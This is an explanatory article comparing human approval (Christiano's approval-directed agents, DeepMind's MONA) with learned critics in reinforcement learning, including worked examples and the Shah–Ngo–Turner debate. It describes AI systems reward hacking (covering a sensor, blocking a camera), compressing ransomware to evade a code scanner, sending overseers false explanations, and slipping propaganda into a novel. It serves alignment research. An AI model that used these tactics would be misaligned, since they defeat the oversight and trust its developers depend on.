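# Human approval or learned return estimates as the source of an AI agent's foresight

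## Returns, learned critics and human approval

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a board game, a simulated workshop or a web browser. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favor actions that lead to more reward. In most tasks worth automating, the reward comes late. Most chess moves earn no reward when played, and a research plan may take months to show whether it was any good. So when the agent acts, it needs some signal about which actions are likely to lead to reward later.

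Standard RL agents learn from experience how useful an action is for the future, often through a learned critic, a model trained on observed rewards to estimate how much reward will follow. Alternatively, a human overseer can rate each action by how useful it looks for the future, without waiting to see the outcome. Paul Christiano proposed building agents around such ratings in 2014 and called them approval-directed agents. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), turns a similar idea into a training method. AI safety researchers care which source an agent uses because recorded rewards are often slightly wrong, and a critic trained on wrong rewards steers the agent toward actions that were rewarded by mistake. They disagree about whether human approval avoids this problem or only moves it elsewhere.

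### Reward, return and value

At each time step t the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards scaled down:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about a third of its full value. Every future reward counts in full at γ = 1, and only the next reward counts at γ = 0. Researchers call an agent trained with γ = 0 myopic.

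Two further quantities build on the return and depend on the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on. The action value Q(s,a), also called the Q-function, is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. A chess player who is a rook up in an unfinished game has received no reward yet, but the position has a high state value.

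An agent given the exact value of every state under optimal play needs to look only one step ahead. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, then takes the action with the largest total. These choices are optimal over the whole future because the state values already account for later rewards. With the optimal Q-function, the agent can skip this calculation and take the action with the highest value. An agent that considers only its next action can therefore act with foresight if the values it uses account for long-term consequences. The dispute over approval is about where those values should come from.

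### How a critic learns

In practice, the agent doesn't know the exact values, so it must estimate them. Actor–critic methods use an actor to pick actions and a critic to estimate values. After each action, both update as follows.

1. The actor takes action a in state s. The agent receives reward r and arrives in state s′.
2. The critic forms a fresh estimate for s out of what just happened: r + γV(s′).
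3. It compares this with its old estimate. The difference, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), is positive when events went better than the critic had estimated.
4. The critic moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way toward the fresh one: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.
5. The actor makes action a more likely in state s if δ was positive, and less likely if it was negative.

The second step passes information about rewards back to earlier states. A reward at the end of a task first raises the value of the state just before it. The next pass raises the value of the state before that, and after enough passes the effect reaches the opening moves. An action that earns nothing itself but makes a large, much later reward possible ends up with a high score. No human has to explain the connection to the agent, or even know that it exists.

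The critic is useful here but not necessary. A simpler method called REINFORCE has no critic. It waits until the episode ends, then adjusts the probability of each action according to the return that followed it. Learning tends to be slower and noisier, but earlier actions still get credit for later rewards. "Ordinary RL" means any method that assigns credit this way, so removing only the critic would leave the safety problem unchanged.

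### The covered sensor

In a hypothetical example, a robot has to put one part into a bin, and a sensor above the bin records successes. On its first move, the robot either covers the sensor or leaves it uncovered, and the recorded reward is 0 in both cases. On its second move, it drops the part into the bin. The recorded reward is then 1 if the sensor is uncovered and 2 if it is covered, because the covered sensor misfires and counts the one part twice.

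Take γ = 1, so there is no discounting, and let the critic start from zero and move halfway toward each fresh estimate (α = ½). Its estimates for the two situations the robot can be in after its first move develop like this:

| Visits to each state | V(sensor uncovered) | V(sensor covered) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| In the limit | 1 | 2 |

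The simplest actor looks one step ahead and adds the critic's estimate to the immediate reward. It compares 0 + 1 with 0 + 2 and covers the sensor. It would have made the same choice after one visit to each state, when the estimates were 0.5 and 1. The critic's estimate of 2 correctly forecasts what the sensor will record. The recording itself is wrong, and the critic carries that error back to an earlier step, where the reward still looks normal.

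Heavier discounting does not help. Both payoffs arrive after the same delay, so the other move is worth γ and covering is worth 2γ, which is more for every γ above zero. At γ = 0 both moves are worth zero, and training gives the robot no reason to prefer either.

Suppose an overseer now rates the robot's first move when the robot makes it. The overseer sees no reason to cover a sensor, and rates leaving it alone at 0.8 and covering it at 0.1. An agent trained with γ = 0 on the sum of reward and approval compares 0 + 0.8 with 0 + 0.1 and leaves the sensor uncovered. This works even if the overseer doesn't know about the double count, because covering the sensor looks pointless. David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, similarly argues in an interview with Filan (2025) that the preparatory moves of such a scheme tend to look weird to people, who then rate them below the ordinary alternatives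 even if they never work out what the scheme is.

Suppose, though, that the overseer stops judging the moves and instead rates each one by the total reward that followed it in past runs, which gives ratings of 1 and 2. The actor covers the sensor again, because the human is now giving it the critic's numbers. In the same interview, Filan makes the general point that if the approval is simply the Q-function of the actual reward, the result is normal RL. A later section discusses the harder question of how much an overseer can safely learn from outcomes.

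### Two kinds of foresight

The robot took account of the future in all three versions of the story, but its foresight came from different sources. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah name the two sources in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper. "Foresight-via-optimization" comes from training that maximizes a sum including later rewards, which gives earlier actions credit for those rewards. "Foresight-via-reward" comes from the person who sets the reward for an action, having already considered what the action will lead to.

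Written as rules for choosing an action, the two look almost the same:

- Ordinary RL picks the action with the highest r(s,a) + expected later rewards.
- Myopic training with approval picks the action with the highest r(s,a) + the overseer's approval of a in s.

Each rule adds to the present reward one number that stands for the future. In ordinary RL that number is based on what happened on earlier occasions, including things nobody noticed, while under approval it is based on what a person expects to happen. Farquhar and colleagues argue that approval makes the agent more predictable, because training then gives it an incentive to use only strategies that make sense to the human raters. That seems right, but training also gives the agent an incentive to act on the overseer's mistaken expectations, and the agent has no reason to learn a good plan if the overseer fails to see its merit.

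### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Covering the sensor is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action. Their standard example is sycophancy, where a chatbot says what the user already believes and immediately gets a good rating. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the high return. The robot's strategy is a multi-step hack because covering the sensor and then doing nothing earns 0, dropping the part under an uncovered sensor earns 1, and only covering the sensor and dropping the part together earns 2.

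A step here ends when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the agent could react to. Whether a hack counts as single-step therefore depends on how the designers divide the task into steps. If the robot can submit "cover the sensor, then drop the part" as one command with one recorded reward, the same trick becomes a single-step hack, and myopic training no longer protects against it. The overseer's ratings given above don't protect against it either, because the honest command now scores 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the dishonest one scores 2 + 0.1 = 2.1.

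Farquhar and colleagues distinguish multi-step hacks from single-step ones because they think multi-step hacks are much harder to catch. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones, and a long enough sequence can take the agent into situations no human has seen before. In the interview with Filan, Lindner describes this as a larger attack surface, since an agent has far more ways to fool its overseer in ten steps than in one. The comparison holds for steps of a fixed size. A single step could still be large enough to do serious damage, so the MONA researchers advise keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

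One of their experiments tests a version of the sensor story in a simple grid world called Camera Dropbox, based on a 2015 design by Stuart Armstrong. The agent can push two blocks into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a block going in. Each block in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01 to encourage speed. The designers want one block in the hole, but the agent can get more reward by using a block to obstruct the camera's view and then pushing both blocks in.

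Farquhar and colleagues computed policies for this world with value iteration, which does the backward pass of values using full knowledge of the rules instead of learning from samples. When they optimized over longer stretches of the future, the resulting policy used the camera trick. When they optimized over a single step and added a far-sighted approval score, the policy pushed in one block and stopped. This is decent evidence that the optimization horizon causes the hack, but the experiment didn't test whether a human could supply the approval scores, because the researchers calculated them from a policy they already knew to behave well.

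### Myopic training and myopic cognition

An agent trained one step at a time may still plan ahead, because myopic training and myopic cognition are different properties. Myopic training reinforces each action using only the feedback for that step. An agent with myopic cognition gives no weight to long-term consequences when it decides what to do.

Training that reinforces single steps can favour computation that looks many steps ahead. The overseer's rating of an action, such as 0.8 or 0.1, is a judgment about the future. In a workshop the robot has never seen, the best way to pick the action the overseer would rate highest may well be to work out where each action leads, since the overseer will be doing the same. Conversely, ordinary RL can produce an agent with no lookahead if every action in its task is rewarded immediately and affects nothing afterwards.

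Language models offer a partial illustration. Their basic training consists of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), but some show signs of planning further ahead. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal workings of their model Claude as it wrote a rhyming couplet, and found that it had chosen "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" before it began the second line. *What's the plan?* (2026) extends the evidence to 23 openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Its test for planning requires that a model represent a later word in advance and that this representation shape the words leading up to it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a compatible result from path-finding puzzles, where models trained for next-token prediction did some of the computation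 for later tokens in advance.

The planning in these studies is modest. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* examines Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Models that were planning to write "accountant" wrote "an" where they would otherwise have written "a", and larger models were better at this kind of planning. When writing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

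A more basic reason for caution is that next-token training is not strictly myopic. Inside these networks, later positions in a text can use the results of computations at earlier positions, so an error on a later word also adjusts the earlier computation. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) separates the two influences in a small model, Pythia-410M. The training signal from the immediate next token was consistently larger than the signal from later tokens, but the latter was present throughout. Some of the models' foresight may also come from imitation, since, as Farquhar and colleagues remark, a next-token predictor can write whole paragraphs by imitating text whose human writers did plan. Language models thus show that internal planning can coexist with a training objective that looks short-sighted, but not how much planning would appear in an agent that learned from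 approval alone, with no credit flowing back from later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA removes the incentive RL creates for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee against them. They do not claim that it makes a model's cognition myopic. If other parts of training have given the model goals of its own, it may pursue those goals over many steps even though nothing in its RL training encouraged it to.

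### What the sensor leaves open

The robot seems to have covered the sensor because of where its foresight came from. A robot indifferent to its second move would have had no reason to touch the sensor on its first, but the overseer's 0.8 also took later moves into account, and it led to the right action. The robot made the bad move when the numbers came from recorded outcomes, whoever entered them, but not when they came from a person's understanding.

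This answer may be weaker than the example suggests, because the robot had only two options and the overseer judged both correctly. If the robot had ten thousand possible first moves, one might be to fit a transparent dust guard that happens to trigger the double count. If the overseer took this for sensible maintenance and rated it at 0.9, an agent that searched hard enough for the highest rating would fit the guard. This would happen even though no later reward affected the first move's rating and every rating was a person's honest opinion. The problem would come from how hard the agent optimizes against an imperfect judge, and critics and overseers are both imperfect judges. Anyone arguing for approval therefore has to show that an overseer's errors are rarer than a critic's, harder for an agent to find, or less harmful when found.

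## The case for taking foresight from human approval

Defenders of approval accept that overseers make mistakes but argue that those mistakes do less damage. In their view, a slightly wrong reward function can make a disaster the highest-scoring result, whereas a slightly wrong judgment of one action usually does little harm beyond that action. Christiano made an informal version of this argument in 2014, and Rohin Shah and Alex Turner refined it in 2020. Farquhar and colleagues later proved a narrower claim about which future events an agent has a reason to influence.

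### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano explains the proposal in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* using a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after long thought, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything on the spot because Arthur predicts his ratings. In the simplest version, Arthur predicts how Hugh would score the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

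If Arthur plays chess, it looks for moves that Hugh would think are good, whereas a goal-directed agent, which picks actions for their expected results, would look for moves that win. Arthur will pass over a brilliant move that Hugh would still reject after hours of study, and it will miss moves that Hugh would admire if it can't tell that he would. Christiano concludes that Arthur's decisions can be no better than the "minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". This limit makes Arthur less capable, but it is also the source of Arthur's safety, since a harmful plan has to look good to Hugh as well as to Arthur.

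Christiano argues that an assistant with this limit could still be useful, because the Hugh in the rule is hypothetical and can do things the real one can't. He can spend hours on a decision that Arthur has to make in a second, and he can "oversee" a thousand Arthurs while the real Hugh is away. He can also judge very small decisions. In chess, he might rate each of Arthur's choices about which line of play to explore next, instead of the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these choices with hours of imagined thought behind each, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

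Christiano also lets the imagined Hugh have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. MONA rules out hindsight, because its approval must not depend on what actually happened. Christiano expected people to strengthen the overseer gradually as the agents improved, an idea that became amplification.

### Ratings under uncertainty

Arthur rarely knows exactly how Hugh would rate an action, so its choice can depend on how Hugh uses the scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. The expected ratings account for how likely each action is to be best, but not for how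 bad a mistake would be.

Hugh can fix this by judging the decision on what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes. For example, he could give 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0.995 for taking a detour and 0 for crossing a bridge that collapses. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now rates higher. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both, and notes that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is considering and why.

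An approval-directed agent is therefore cautious only if the overseer's ratings reward caution. Christiano suggests that in high-stakes settings Hugh, the overseer, should sometimes favor the action "ask the real Hugh", even when Arthur, the agent, already predicts him correctly. Arthur will then also ask when its prediction is wrong and nothing indicates the error.

### Failing gracefully

Christiano expects approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully" when people set them up slightly wrong. If an apathetic overseer judged proposed actions only superficially, the agent would do careless work, and people would soon notice unless the overseer had approved of actions that hid the problem. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous because it would pursue that goal with all its ability and have a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it.

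The same reasoning applies if Arthur turns out smarter than Hugh expected. The extra intelligence mostly goes unused, because Arthur can't use it for plans that Hugh wouldn't endorse. Christiano also values the lack of fixed commitments. Designers don't have to decide in advance what Arthur should want in a situation nobody foresaw, and if Hugh approves of looking for flaws in Arthur's design, Arthur will look for them.

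In the discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu", which takes the agent to the wrong page. At the next step the overseer can see what happened and approves going back, then approves a click on "Book". The agent gets the table, though a little inefficiently.

This works because the mistake was easy to see and easy to undo. If the overseer had approved a payment to a fraudster, the next judgment would have come too late. A later judgment also wouldn't help with the dust guard that secretly makes the sensor count double, because the overseer would still see nothing wrong. Graceful failure is therefore plausible for inattention and ordinary confusion, but less convincing for errors that stay hidden.

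### Approval inside the agent's reasoning

Predicting Hugh is hard, and a system that does it well may need to plan. Arthur might run a calculation because the result will help it predict Hugh's rating. Arthur would then have an internal goal of predicting accurately, and the usual worries about goal-directed agents could apply to that part of it.

Christiano's answer is to make the internal steps approval-directed as well. Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly, not because it serves the goal of prediction. Christiano argues that if Hugh's judgments are coherent, steps Hugh rates highly will add up to behavior he approves of, just as steps toward a goal add up to behavior that reaches it.

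He thinks the result could be safer than an agent that maximizes approval. An agent that searches thousands of actions for the highest rating will find the dust guard. An internally approval-directed agent would first have to decide to look for actions that Hugh misjudges, and Hugh would give that decision a low rating. This is the Arbital essay's most direct reply to the problem of optimizing hard against an imperfect judge. It assumes that Hugh can follow the agent's reasoning well enough to rate it, and he would still not object to an ordinary search that happened to turn up the guard.

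Christiano admits that approval can't guide every operation. A program moves data from one storage slot in the processor to another because that is the next instruction. If it first had to work out whether Hugh would approve, it would have to move more data to do so, and would never finish. Arthur's lowest-level operations must therefore follow fixed instructions and simple rules of thumb, which someone chose because they tend to produce approved behavior. Goal-directed agents have the same limit, since their lowest-level operations don't involve thinking about the goal either.

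What happens above that floor is less clear. Christiano asks whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behavior inside it, and he calls this probably the most important follow-up question. He guesses that the answer depends on how AI develops.

In 2014 Christiano was pessimistic about producing approval-directed agents through a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and keeps those that behave well. Such a search gives designers little control over how the agents work inside, and an agent that earns high approval in tests may not seek approval elsewhere. The same concern applies to neural networks, because gradient descent, the standard training method, also selects for behavior. Christiano later withdrew his conclusion and said that such methods could probably produce approval-directed agents. This was a judgment about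 where research would lead, and he did not provide a worked-out method.

### Small errors in rewards and in approval

Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, gave the position its most compact form in 2020. He was replying to Richard Ngo, who had argued that myopic training brings no clear safety benefit. Shah's argument can be set out in steps:

1. Someone has to predict which actions will turn out well. Some effects take decades, and training can't wait for them.
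2. In ordinary RL the agent makes those predictions, and it learns whatever earns the most reward.
3. People specify rewards imperfectly. Under most simple reward functions, a capable agent earns more if it also pursues what researchers call convergent instrumental subgoals, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any long-term aim. A small error in the reward function can therefore make a catastrophe the best-scoring outcome.
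4. Under approval, an attempt to gain power scores well only if the overseer thinks that it is the right thing to do. An overseer with slightly mistaken ideas about berry picking will still reject a plan to seize the whole forest.
5. Small errors in approval are therefore unlikely to give an agent an incentive to cause a catastrophe. Until someone finds another way to trust the agent's own predictions, a human should do the predicting, with AI help if necessary.

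The argument is only about what training rewards. Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training needn't produce myopic cognition, and he didn't count myopic cognition among the main benefits of myopic training. Similarly, Lindner says in the interview with Filan that MONA mostly addresses outer misalignment, where training rewards the bad behavior, and does much less about inner misalignment, where a model has bad tendencies that training never rewarded.

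Shah supports the third step with the long list of agents that have found unintended ways to score. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each move would not have approved of the circling, but Shah conceded that a person handing out the rewards would probably have stopped it too. The example is therefore evidence for using human judgment instead of automatic scoring, but only weak evidence for using approval instead of reward.

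Shah's fallback argument is that people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards. He thinks they mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and work out consequences only when a situation is new. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research that gives this some support. Human trainers in that research often took the future into account in their feedback, which suggests that people tend to give approval even when an algorithm expects plain rewards. None of this tests how overseers behave when a powerful agent proposes something dangerous that looks useful, which is the most important part of the argument.

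The fourth step also depends on what counts as a small error. Shah's conclusion seems right if the overseer misrates a few scattered actions. But a single false belief can also be a small error, and it can raise the ratings of thousands of actions that all lead toward the same outcome.

### Many judgments would have to go wrong together

In the same exchange, Turner, an alignment researcher known for mathematical work on power-seeking, made a related point about takeovers, which require many actions. In ordinary RL, one badly specified reward at the end can reinforce all of those actions. If an overseer judges each action separately, no single reward reinforces the whole sequence, and a dangerous policy has to win approval for each action.

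He illustrated this with an agent that is supposed to give him a fun day. Any measure of his fun will be imperfect, and an agent that maximizes such a measure may take over the world to secure a high score, even though he wouldn't enjoy that. Suppose instead that the agent maximizes his approval of each action, and that he approves of actions he expects to lead to a fun adventure. The agent would still protect itself to some extent, because he wouldn't approve of it breaking itself. But it would move toward world domination only if he expected each step to lead to a fun adventure.

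Requiring several approvals could make a dangerous plan much less likely to go through, depending on how independent the overseer's errors are. Suppose a plan needs five approvals, and the overseer wrongly grants each with a probability of one in ten. If the errors are independent, the overseer would grant all five once in 100,000 attempts. If all five depend on the same false belief, that rises to once in ten. Turner called the judgments only "quasi-independently" made, and the same person makes all of them, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two.

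The separate-judgments argument still explains why scoring actions isn't dangerous in itself. An agent that gave every action a random score and took the highest-scoring one would wander aimlessly. As Ngo pointed out, any such behavior is optimal under some reward function, but hardly anyone would write that function. Turner and Shah are comparing the approval people would actually give with the rewards they would actually write.

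### Judging the plan before it takes effect

An agent could also get high ratings by changing the overseer. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) defends approval as an answer to this problem, though he doubts that the amplification schemes Christiano built around the idea would work well.

He starts from a comparison by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An agent built to maximize the output of a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) can edit the formula so that it returns a higher number. Designers can prevent this by having the agent evaluate its plans with the current formula. Editing the formula then looks like a bad plan, because a higher output from the edited formula doesn't raise the plan's score under the current one. Demski suggests treating the human the same way. The current human will generally give the plan "brainwash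 the human" a low rating, even though the same human would rate it highly after being brainwashed.

Byrnes thinks people sometimes work like this. Someone who takes pride in honesty often admires a person who values honesty. The admirer might well win that person's praise by pretending to be honest, but the plan already feels shameful because the admirer imagines how that person would react to it now. Byrnes concedes that other motives may outweigh the shame. The example shows that a general intelligence can have a motive of this kind, though not that any known training method would produce one.

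Two problems remain, and Byrnes says he doesn't know how to solve them. A useful AI would have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so a learned substitute would have to replace the human, and it may make mistakes. The human may also lack the knowledge to judge a plan at all. Byrnes imagines an AI proposing to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", an invented term that means nothing to its overseer.

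### Staying in the spotlight

Farquhar and colleagues write the MONA rule with rᴵ for the instantaneous reward and rᴬ for the overseer's approval. In each state s, the agent's policy π should pick

π(s) = argmaxₐ [ rᴵ(s,a) + rᴬ(s,a) ]

where argmaxₐ means "the action a that makes the total largest". In practice an overseer can give one score that covers both parts. The approval part can come from human ratings, a hand-written rule, a model of human judgments or an entire research project, if training can wait that long.

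Shah traces the idea to Christiano, whose agent Arthur uses a prediction of Hugh's approval each time it acts. A MONA agent instead receives approval during training and afterwards relies on whatever the training produced.

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, showed that RL agents also find strategies outside that area. Research on scalable oversight tries to help people judge more kinds of behavior. MONA instead removes the agent's incentive to pursue strategies that people don't understand. The agent therefore also gives up excellent strategies that its overseers can't appreciate, and Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend that tradeoff for the systems of early 2025.

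One of their scenarios shows why this might work even against tricks the overseer has never thought of. An agent being trained to make money through a computer discovers that it can send ransomware. The developers already scan outgoing code, so they catch the ransomware. If they penalize the agent for setting off the scanner and continue with ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would learn to do this only if compressing the code looked better to the overseer than not compressing it, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

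Errors in approval may therefore be harder for an agent to exploit, and less harmful. Farquhar and colleagues also expect the remaining single-step hacks to produce mostly useless behavior, whereas rewarding outcomes over a long horizon strengthens the incentive to seek power.

### What the agent has a reason to influence

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper states the central claim precisely. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which points represent an agent's action, the states of the world and the rewards, and arrows run from causes to effects. The rewards that the agent maximizes when it takes this action are marked as utilities.

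An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if it could achieve a higher utility by controlling that thing. Everitt and others showed in earlier work that the diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a utility.

Write aᵢ for the agent's current action and sᵢ for the state it directly affects. According to the theorem:

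- An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over sᵢ and every later state, and over the current reward and every later reward.
- A MONA agent has a control incentive over sᵢ, rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ, but not over any later state or reward.

The proof consists of following the arrows. In ordinary RL every reward from now on is a utility. One can start at the action, pass through each state in turn and arrive at any later reward:

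aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Everything on a path from an action to a utility passes the test. In MONA, the only utilities are the two rewards for the current step, so everything on the paths aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴵᵢ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴬᵢ passes. Later states do not, because no arrow leads from them back to either reward.

The later double count therefore gives the robot no reason to cover the sensor, even if the robot knows that the double count would follow.

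### What the theorem leaves open

The result follows easily from the diagram, so it depends mostly on whether the diagram is right. The diagram has no arrow from later states to the current approval. If overseers wait to see what happens before they rate, they add that arrow, and the incentive to influence later states returns.

The theorem also describes the training objective, not the agent that training produces. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that reasons about its own situation and uses a single step to commit its future selves to a course that serves its goals. One reader of the post compares successive steps to generations in an economic model, each of which maximizes its own utility but may still try to constrain the next. MONA doesn't reward this, but the kind of agent that does well in training might be inclined to do it anyway.

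The theorem also doesn't rule out multi-step hacks that happen by accident, since each step toward one might be the step that humans like best. Farquhar and colleagues tried to prove something stronger and found that even plausible statements fail, such as the claim that looking further ahead always earns more reward. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent that optimizes over one step gets the best possible return of 91, while one that optimizes over two steps gets −91. A short-sighted agent can stumble into a reward hack by the same kind of luck. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search, which seems reasonable when good-looking but harmful outcomes are hard to reach by chance.

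The most serious gap is in the theorem itself, which includes rᴬᵢ among the things a MONA agent has an incentive to control. The agent gains by convincing the overseer that an action will turn out well, whether or not it will. Farquhar and colleagues allow agents to explain their actions before the overseer rates them, but warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely. Suppose the robot can attach a message to its first move, and claims that the sensor is overheating and needs a cover. If the overseer believes this and raises the rating for covering the sensor from 0.1 to 0.9, covering it scores higher than the honest move, which is rated 0.8. The robot then collects the double count on its second move, although it had no incentive to aim for that.

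## The case that approval only moves the value function into the overseer

The robot's message about an overheating sensor worked because the overseer predicted what would follow from covering the sensor and rated the predicted outcome. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that useful approval generally must come from forecasts like this. An overseer who trains a capable agent must estimate how much good each action will eventually do, and such an estimate is a value function. If Ngo is right, replacing ordinary RL with approval moves the value function from a critic to a person's head but leaves the agent's incentives much the same.

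### Turning approval into reward

Let M(s,a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s. A myopic agent that has learned M perfectly takes the action with the highest M. Ngo showed that an ordinary RL agent would make the same choices if it had the right reward function.

Under the optimal policy, the value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

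Q(s,a) = R(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

Ngo put M in place of Q and solved for the reward:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′,a′)

With this reward, M satisfies the equation that defines the optimal Q-function. If approvals are bounded and γ is below 1, only one function satisfies it, so M is the optimal Q-function of R. This also holds when the next state is random, because the formula subtracts the best approval available in whichever state follows.

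Suppose γ = 0.9 and the overseer rates two actions at 0.9 and 0.2. The best approval available is 1.0 after one action and 0.5 after the other.

| Approval of the action | Best next approval | Reward R | R + 0.9 × best next approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 − 0.90 = 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25 | 0.2 |

The last column is what an ordinary RL agent would compare, and it matches the original approvals.

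Without the subtracted term, an ordinary RL agent rewarded with raw approvals would gain by reaching states where the overseer rates generously, and might flatter or mislead the overseer to get there. Under Ngo's formula, entering such a state reduces the agent's reward by as much as the best-rated action there can later add. Over a whole run, most of the terms cancel, leaving the approval of the first action minus a discounted penalty for each later action that falls short of the best-rated one. The equivalence therefore doesn't make it safe to maximize total approval over time.

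Ngo also applied the equivalence in the other direction, using the optimal Q-function of any given reward function as the approval. An ordinary RL agent benefits from planning because it needs to find states with high reward, and the myopic agent benefits from the same planning because it needs to identify actions with high Q-values. Ngo concluded that the two kinds of training can produce the same dangerous long-term behavior, for the same reasons.

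### The same best policy, but different mistakes

Turner objected that the equivalence proves too much, since it also covers an agent that scores its actions at random. Most reward functions favor power-seeking, but that doesn't mean such an agent seeks power. To find out whether approval is dangerous, one has to look at how people produce it.

Turner also noted that a reward based only on outcomes can't always match the overseer's approval. Suppose a robot can reach a bin by going around a colleague's desk or by driving over it, and both routes leave the workshop in the same state. The overseer might rate the routes 0.9 and 0.1, but a reward that depends only on the resulting state must be the same for both. Designers often reward outcomes, so the reward that matches human approval may be very different from one they would write.

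Shah accepted the equivalence and agreed that a reward derived from good approval would be safe too, but he saw no reason to make the conversion. With approval, the agent learns immediately which action was better, whereas with the converted reward it has to work this out again over many steps. His main objection was that the equivalence compares the two kinds of feedback only when both are perfect, so it doesn't address his point about small errors.

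Demski agreed with Ngo that "myopic" can mislead. If a far-sighted RL system supplies the scores for a one-step agent, the agent inherits that system's problems. Demski suggested that a useful definition of myopic training should instead require that small errors in the feedback be unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome.

His example used HCH, an idealized tree of people who answer questions by passing parts of them to other people in the tree. An agent that learns to imitate the tree's answers makes scattered mistakes if random errors affect each answer separately. But if someone deep in the tree reaches a wrong conclusion about human values, and many other answers rely on it, the error spreads much as it does in ordinary RL.

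Demski's test makes the dispute more concrete. Suppose a reward ten steps from now is too high by 1. With γ = 0.9, ordinary RL overvalues an action that leads there by about 0.35, and the actions in between by more. An overseer who judges each action by a separate rule of thumb might make a comparable mistake only once, but one who rates every action by imagining the tenth step will repeat the mistake in all the earlier ratings. Ngo similarly said that the size of the error in the process that generates approvals matters, not the number of states it affects.

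The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't influence the training setup. If the agent can overwrite its feedback with high numbers at certain steps, ordinary RL gives it a reason to seek out those steps, while myopic training teaches it only to tamper when the opportunity is already there. Ngo doubted that this difference matters much, because even basic precautions would make it hard to alter the training code by accident. An agent that managed it would probably have wanted to already, and the real problem would be where that desire came from.

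Manipulating people is different because an agent can manipulate them slightly without intending to, and training can then reinforce that behavior. Ngo found this argument for myopic training somewhat persuasive but thought a capable myopic agent would have the same problem.

### A novel written one paragraph at a time

Ngo imagined an agent that learns to write bestselling novels. Its designers worry that a whole book could manipulate the overseer, so they have the agent submit one paragraph at a time, on the assumption that a single paragraph can't do much. The plan fails as follows:

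1. The agent plans a good novel that contains pro-AI propaganda spread over many paragraphs, and submits the first paragraph.
2. The overseer can't tell from one paragraph whether the book will sell, so they predict the rest.
3. An accurate prediction includes the propaganda, which influences the overseer.
4. The overseer rates the first paragraph slightly higher, and training reinforces the agent's habit of planning manipulative books.

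No reward flows back from later paragraphs. The overseer's imagination brings their effect forward instead.

Ngo argued that an overseer who predicts the book will contain propaganda, without imagining what it says, wouldn't know whether the propaganda helps the book sell. To know that, they would have to analyze it closely enough to understand its effect on readers. He also assumed that the overseer can't identify manipulative passages in advance, because an overseer who could wouldn't need myopic training.

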